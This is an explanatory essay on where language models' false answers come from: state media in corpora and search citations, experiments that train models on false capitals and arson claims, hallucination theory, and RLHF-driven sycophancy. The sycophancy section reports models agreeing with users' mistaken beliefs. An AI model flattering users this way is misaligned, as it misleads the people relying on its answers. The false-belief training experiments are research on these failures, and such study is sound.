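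People who talk to a vintage model may still take its answers as evidence of what people in its period valued. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people talk to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its verdicts on four of the moral questions. Before and after, participants rated how much people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. On a seven-point scale, the average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who talked to Talkie and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who talked to GPT-5.5. The Talkie group's ratings may have become more accurate, because decades of surveys give little sign that people have become less moral. But a model of what people published, giving verdicts on four contested subjects, is poor evidence of how much people in 1930 valued kindness.

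### State media in the training data

Governments can skew corpora of present-day writing. Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues studied this in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). According to the summary of this line of research in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), multilingual training corpora contain media that the Chinese state coordinates, and further pretraining on this material made models more favourable to the Chinese government. Like the experiment on the Australian bushfires, the pretraining result is good evidence that the text caused the change.

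*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* extends the search beyond China. It introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles and identifies state media from 136 countries, in 114 languages, in pretraining corpora. Finding an article in a corpus doesn't show that it changed a model, and the influence of state media may differ between languages. Suppose state media supply 2% of the English text about a government's record but 50% of the text in the country's own language. A model that draws mostly on text in the language of the question could then give an answer much more favourable to the government in the country's language than in English.

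*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) reports earlier research which found that models tend to be more favourable to a government in the language of its country when the media there are less free. This comparison can't separate the effect of state articles from that of writing by ordinary people who support their government or are afraid to criticise it.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which introduces a multilingual European model, argues that fear can skew a corpus even if it contains no state articles. In 2023, Russia extended its ban on what it calls LGBT propaganda, which in effect made it a crime to disagree in public with the state's position on LGBT rights. Russian web pages on the subject are therefore likely to give one view, even if many Russians privately hold another. A model trained on those pages is in Radha's position, because the pages don't show whether few people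 disagree or many disagree but stay silent.

TildeOpen's developers respond by filtering Russian text on such topics. This reduces the skew but can't restore what people were afraid to write. If a corpus has 80 documents that support the state's view and 5 that oppose it, 94% are supportive. Removing half of the supportive documents only lowers that share to 89%. A developer who wanted the corpus to match what Russians think would have to know how much more often supporters write than opponents, and the listener in the rainmaking example lacked the same ratio. Filtering also requires someone to decide which view is overrepresented, and a government could use the same technique to remove its critics.

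### What chatbots find when they search

Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so they can repeat state media that was not in their training data. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* measured which news outlets seven AI systems cite. Overall, none of the systems cited state-controlled outlets significantly more than those outlets' traffic would predict. But when users in 16 countries asked in their national language, the systems cited the country's own state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as its commercial outlets with the same share of traffic.

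This was because the systems cited the matched commercial outlets at only 0.61 times their share of traffic. They cited state-controlled outlets almost exactly in proportion to traffic, at 1.01 times their share. One possible reason is that commercial publishers more often charge readers or block automated visitors. If so, independent newspapers that protect their income in these ways could lose influence over chatbots, while government funding keeps state outlets free to read.

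State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of citations when people asked in the country's own language, and the same outlets received 6.0% when people asked in English. Questions in Mandarin produced 2.5 times as many citations of Chinese state-controlled outlets as questions in English, and the ratio for Russian was 5.3. A person who reads only Russian may therefore get more state media from a chatbot than an English speaker who asks the same model the same question.

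A model's false answer can come from its training or from a web search, and the answer alone doesn't show which. This is the issue in the dispute over the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material. Its articles might enter training corpora, or they might only turn up in searches on subjects that few other sites cover. Asking the same model the same question with search switched off would help to distinguish the two. If the falsehood disappears, the developer can correct the answer almost at once by blocking the sites. If it persists, the model probably learned it in training, and blocking the sites will not remove it.

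## Where the comparison between readers and models fails

Solomon wants to know what women are capable of, and he believes what he says when he calls them bad at abstract thought. A language model may not want to know anything or believe what it says. Its training corpus is also far broader than the testimony Solomon hears in his village, and some of its mistakes don't come from testimony.

### Predicting what people write

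Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the chewing-gum myth as often as its corpus repeats it. Solomon, by contrast, was trying to learn the truth about women, and he failed. He would still answer correctly if we asked him what his neighbours say about women, and a pretrained model's prediction is more like that answer than like his belief.

This makes the comparison fail for a model that has only been pretrained, because such a model has made no mistake that skewed testimony could explain. It weakens the comparison less once developers have post-trained the model to answer questions, because people who ask it something usually want the truth.

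Post-training reveals another difference. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that post-training reduces some of the errors that models copy from their corpus, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, so it probably doesn't teach all these corrections one by one. More likely, the model had already learned both what most people say and what careful sources say, and post-training made it answer like the careful sources. Solomon's teacher could keep rewarding him for careful answers without changing what he says about women, because he knows no better account.

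So the comparison works best where the corpus also lacks a better account. Even if Talkie's developers rewarded it heavily for accuracy, it could hardly learn that human cells have 46 chromosomes unless the rewards or some leaked text conveyed that number.

### One answer and many speakers

A model can continue one passage as a flat-earther would and the next as an astronomer would, so a single output may reflect the passage more than anything we could call the model's belief. Solomon's belief, by contrast, affects both whom he hires and what he tells his daughter.

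A model's answers can differ greatly depending on how it is tested. After Tian and Rizoiu trained models on 1,000 false statements per country, the models nearly always chose the false capital in direct comparisons, but did so in only a minority of guessing games.

In the game, each of eight cities has a code of seven yes-or-no digits. Each question asks whether the capital is one of the four cities with a "yes" in a particular place, and a fixed rule picks the city whose code is closest to the model's seven answers. Any two codes differ in four places, so four of the questions separate Paris from Berlin, and a single wrong answer doesn't change which city is picked. Berlin beats Paris only if the model gives the answer in Berlin's code to at least three of those four questions, or to two of them with enough confidence to break the tie.

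On a question of this kind, the smallest model gave the false capital's answer 42.4% of the time after false training and about 28% of the time after truthful training. If its answers were independent, the chance of at least three out of four would be

$$4\times 0.424^3\times 0.576+0.424^4\approx 21\%$$

after false training, and about 7% after truthful training. The rule actually chose the false capital 21.3% and 6.9% of the time. Such close agreement is probably partly luck, but it suggests that most of the gap arises before the rule does anything. A model that always ranks Berlin above Paris in a direct comparison gives the matching answer to a yes-or-no question less than half the time.

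A correct direct answer can also mislead an auditor. With only 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which its choice switched from the true capital to the false one. The true capital's lead had shrunk from a factor of about 100 million to about 1.2, measured per token, and an auditor who checked only which capital the model preferred would miss that change.

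People aren't perfectly consistent either, and one error in the experiment on the Australian bushfires looks much more human. Of the 15 answers that falsely reported arrests for arson, only seven gave the number in the posts, 183. Others said 133, 18 or 13. Tian and Rizoiu compare this with fuzzy-trace theory in psychology, which holds that people remember the gist of what they read for longer than they remember the exact details.

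They also rewrote the posts to test the number separately from the wording. When the posts described arrests for arson but gave the correct figure of 24, 58% of the model's responses still made the false claim. When the posts gave the figure of 183 but described charges, none of the responses did. The model retained much the same thing as a newspaper reader who remembers that arsonists started the fires but not how many arsonists there were.

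Disunity therefore limits the comparison but does not rule it out. One wrong answer is poor evidence that a model has anything like Solomon's belief, but in tests of belief depth, some falsehoods did carry over to other tasks.

### A corpus that contains the dissenters

Most current models are not directly comparable to Solomon, because he never reads a book by a woman and the web text they are trained on includes many. The models are more like the people Levy writes about, who could easily look up the scientific consensus on vaccines and reject it anyway.

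If the woman in Solomon's village showed him an error in a mathematics book, one page of working could outweigh everything his neighbours had told him about the book. In pretraining, however, a dissenting document competes with all the others. One careful refutation among four repetitions of a myth is only a fifth of the text on the subject, and it can have more influence than that only if the model learns to predict it from the context.

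A broad corpus can still be narrow on an obscure subject, such as a herbal remedy that hardly anyone but its sellers writes about. The rest of the corpus then helps only if the model can learn that sellers exaggerate from text about other subjects.

Having the truth in the corpus may make an error easier to repair. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, false capitals replaced the true ones in the training text. After further training on the true capitals, the models passed 96.4–100% of the direct comparisons but picked the right city in only 10.8% of games, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Models that had seen only true statements scored 88.4% after the same further training. In another experiment, the training text contained both the false statements and the true ones, and the models scored 82.7% after correction. The experiments also differed in how they assigned the false capitals,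 so the presence of the truth may not explain the whole difference.

### Reading without choosing

A model in pretraining can't skip a document, question its author or look for missing figures, so it makes no sense to fault it for not reading more widely. Any duty to look further falls on its developers, who chose the corpus.

Readers' freedom to inquire matters less to the mechanism than it seems to. Solomon and Radha can use that freedom so little that they depend on what reaches them almost as much as a model does.

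Once a model is in use, the difference is larger. A chatbot with a search engine can look things up more easily than Solomon could, and it may change its answer when a user shows it better evidence. But the conversation doesn't alter the numbers that the model learned in training. Unless the software saves the correction or the developer trains on it, the next user gets the old answer. It is as if Solomon became a little less sure after listening to a traveller, then woke up the next morning as sure as before. Five travellers in one conversation could bring him to an open mind, but he couldn't add up what travellers told him on different days.

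The comparison fails for anything that depends on a lifetime of experience, because people keep gathering evidence as they live, while a model gets most of its evidence during training and little afterward.

### Facts that the corpus never taught

Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Presumably nobody had written that he was born on any of those dates. Researchers call such plausible inventions hallucinations.

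Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce hallucinations even if every statement in the corpus were true. They compare generating statements with the easier task of sorting them. Mix true statements with an equal number of random errors, and use the model as a judge that accepts a statement if its probability is greater than 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Then

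$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;2\times\text{misclassification rate}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The error rate is how often the model generates a false statement, the misclassification rate is how often it misjudges whether a statement is valid, and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The term *δ* is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total frequency in the training text. Roughly, a model that fits its corpus well will generate some false statements if it can't tell them from true ones.

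Take a person whose birthday appears nowhere in the corpus. Of 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong, and the model can do no better than give each a probability of 1/365. This is just under the cutoff of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. It is therefore wrong about half of the mixture, and *δ* is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least

$$2\times\tfrac{1}{2}-\tfrac{1}{364}-0\approx 99.7\%$$

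which is also how often a random date would be wrong. A model that always output "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict the corpus terribly, and *δ* would be large.

Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how many facts a model will lack. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to find others he hasn't seen yet. Likewise, if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, many others probably don't appear at all, and a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. It should rarely hallucinate about national capitals, because they appear often.

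Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this by training very simple models on facts about films, using text that contained no false statements. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%.

They also trained small language models on invented biographies. For one model, they skewed the text by repeating a random 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training, and hallucinations fell by about 40%. Repetition at that stage made hallucination worse in two models of another design, which benefited only from repetition at the start. Still, the first result is nearly the reverse of what happens with a popular myth, since an unrepresentative selection of the facts led to fewer errors. That model had not learned much more, but it became more likely to generate the facts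 it had learned best.

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. If tests deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model's confidence was above 75%.

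*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also tests a simple remedy, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. On 4,326 factual questions, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14%, while its correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. A common falsehood would usually pass this check. For example, the model that gives the chewing-gum myth a probability of 0.94 would repeat it in both answers 88% of the time.

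Language models make some errors that don't come from missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in each of ten attempts. The model receives words in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which makes letters hard to count. A related model that writes out its reasoning spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one D. No one in Solomon's village makes a mistake like this, though GPT-3's failed multiplication is similar.

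### Agreement with the user

Post-training can also add errors of its own. Models often become more sycophantic after it, meaning that they agree more readily with a user's false belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how this can happen in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer, and training then shifts the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. In an idealised version, the new probability of an answer *y* with score *r*(*y*) is

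$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\propto\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where *β* sets how strongly the scores affect the chatbot.

Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time. If raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 73% of the time, a standard scoring model will learn to score agreement one point higher than correction. With *β* at 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, which raises the rate of agreement to 40%. With *β* at 2, the rate rises to 65%. If raters had preferred the correction by the same margin, the rate would fall to 8% with *β* at 1. Agreement can therefore rise even if nobody tells the chatbot anything false about the subject.

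Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available scoring models on factual questions to which a user had suggested a wrong answer. Answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that didn't on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. The more answers it wrote, the more often the chosen answer agreed with the user on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and the less often it did on the rest. So human feedback can teach a model to correct people as well as to flatter them.

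Raters may prefer agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If they share it, their ratings can pass their culture's skew to the chatbot, even if its developers have balanced the corpus. Sycophancy and Solomon's error have a common source only in this case. In other cases, sycophancy is more like loyalty or politeness than like following misleading evidence.

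For an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Human ratings can't explain every case of sycophancy, however. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines OLMo 3, a model whose training data is public. OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after the stage that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Two other language models wrote most of those pairs, with a strong model providing the preferred answers and a weak one the rejected answers. The more sycophantic the source of the preferred answers was relative to the source of the rejected ones, the more sycophantic the trained model became.

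The preference pairs don't seem to teach agreement in any obvious way. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) found no sycophantic signal in them, and removing 30,000 suspect pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly. Earlier training stages may contribute too. According to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), the stage in which OLMo 3 learned from model answers used about 17 times as many examples as the preference stage used pairs.

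A model that is unsure of its answer has some reason to change it when a usually reliable person disagrees. But in a common test, the user just says a response is wrong and tells the model to admit the mistake. Training the model on preferred answers presumably doesn't make the user more reliable, so a sharp rise in agreement after that training is hard to explain as better use of evidence.

### Telling the errors apart

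If these explanations are right, the same changes should affect the errors differently. In the table, a balanced corpus has, from the start of training, at least as many accurate documents on a subject as false ones, and an enlarged corpus has more text in the same proportions.

| Kind of error | Corpus balanced | Corpus enlarged | Correct answer added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common falsehood, such as the chewing-gum myth | Becomes less frequent | Persists | Often disappears, but returns in the next conversation |
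| Invented rare fact, such as a birthday | Hardly changes, because no false account caused it | Becomes less frequent for facts that the new text repeats | Disappears for that fact, but not for other rare facts |
| Failed skill, such as counting letters | Hardly changes | May improve, though a better method helps more | Disappears for that word, but not for the next one |
| Agreement with a mistaken user | Hardly changes unless post-training changes too | Hardly changes | May disappear, but a false "correction" may work equally well |

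These are predictions, and nobody has run all twelve tests on one model. Balancing the corpus from the start is also different from removing the false documents later. Leaving out the false statements was not enough when Tian and Rizoiu continued to train models on text that left out the affected countries. The number of answers that began with a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Changing the prompt is by far the easiest test because it requires no retraining, but it can mislead. Models trained on tens of thousands of invented documents often kept asserting a false claim when researchers argued against it, so a falsehood that persists after correction may still come from skewed text. A model that has never seen a person's birthday should also accept almost any date a user gives it, which isn't sycophancy. Testing for sycophancy requires a question that the model answers correctly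 when nobody suggests an answer.

One mistake can have several causes at once. Suppose a user writes that cracking his knuckles must be giving him arthritis, and the chatbot agrees. It may have learned the myth from its corpus, or it may agree with whatever he says. A developer could ask the question several more times without the user's opinion. If the chatbot now says that knuckle-cracking is harmless, it was probably just agreeing with him. If it repeats the myth every time, skewed text is the more likely cause. The developer could check this by training another copy on a corpus in which more of the documents get it right.
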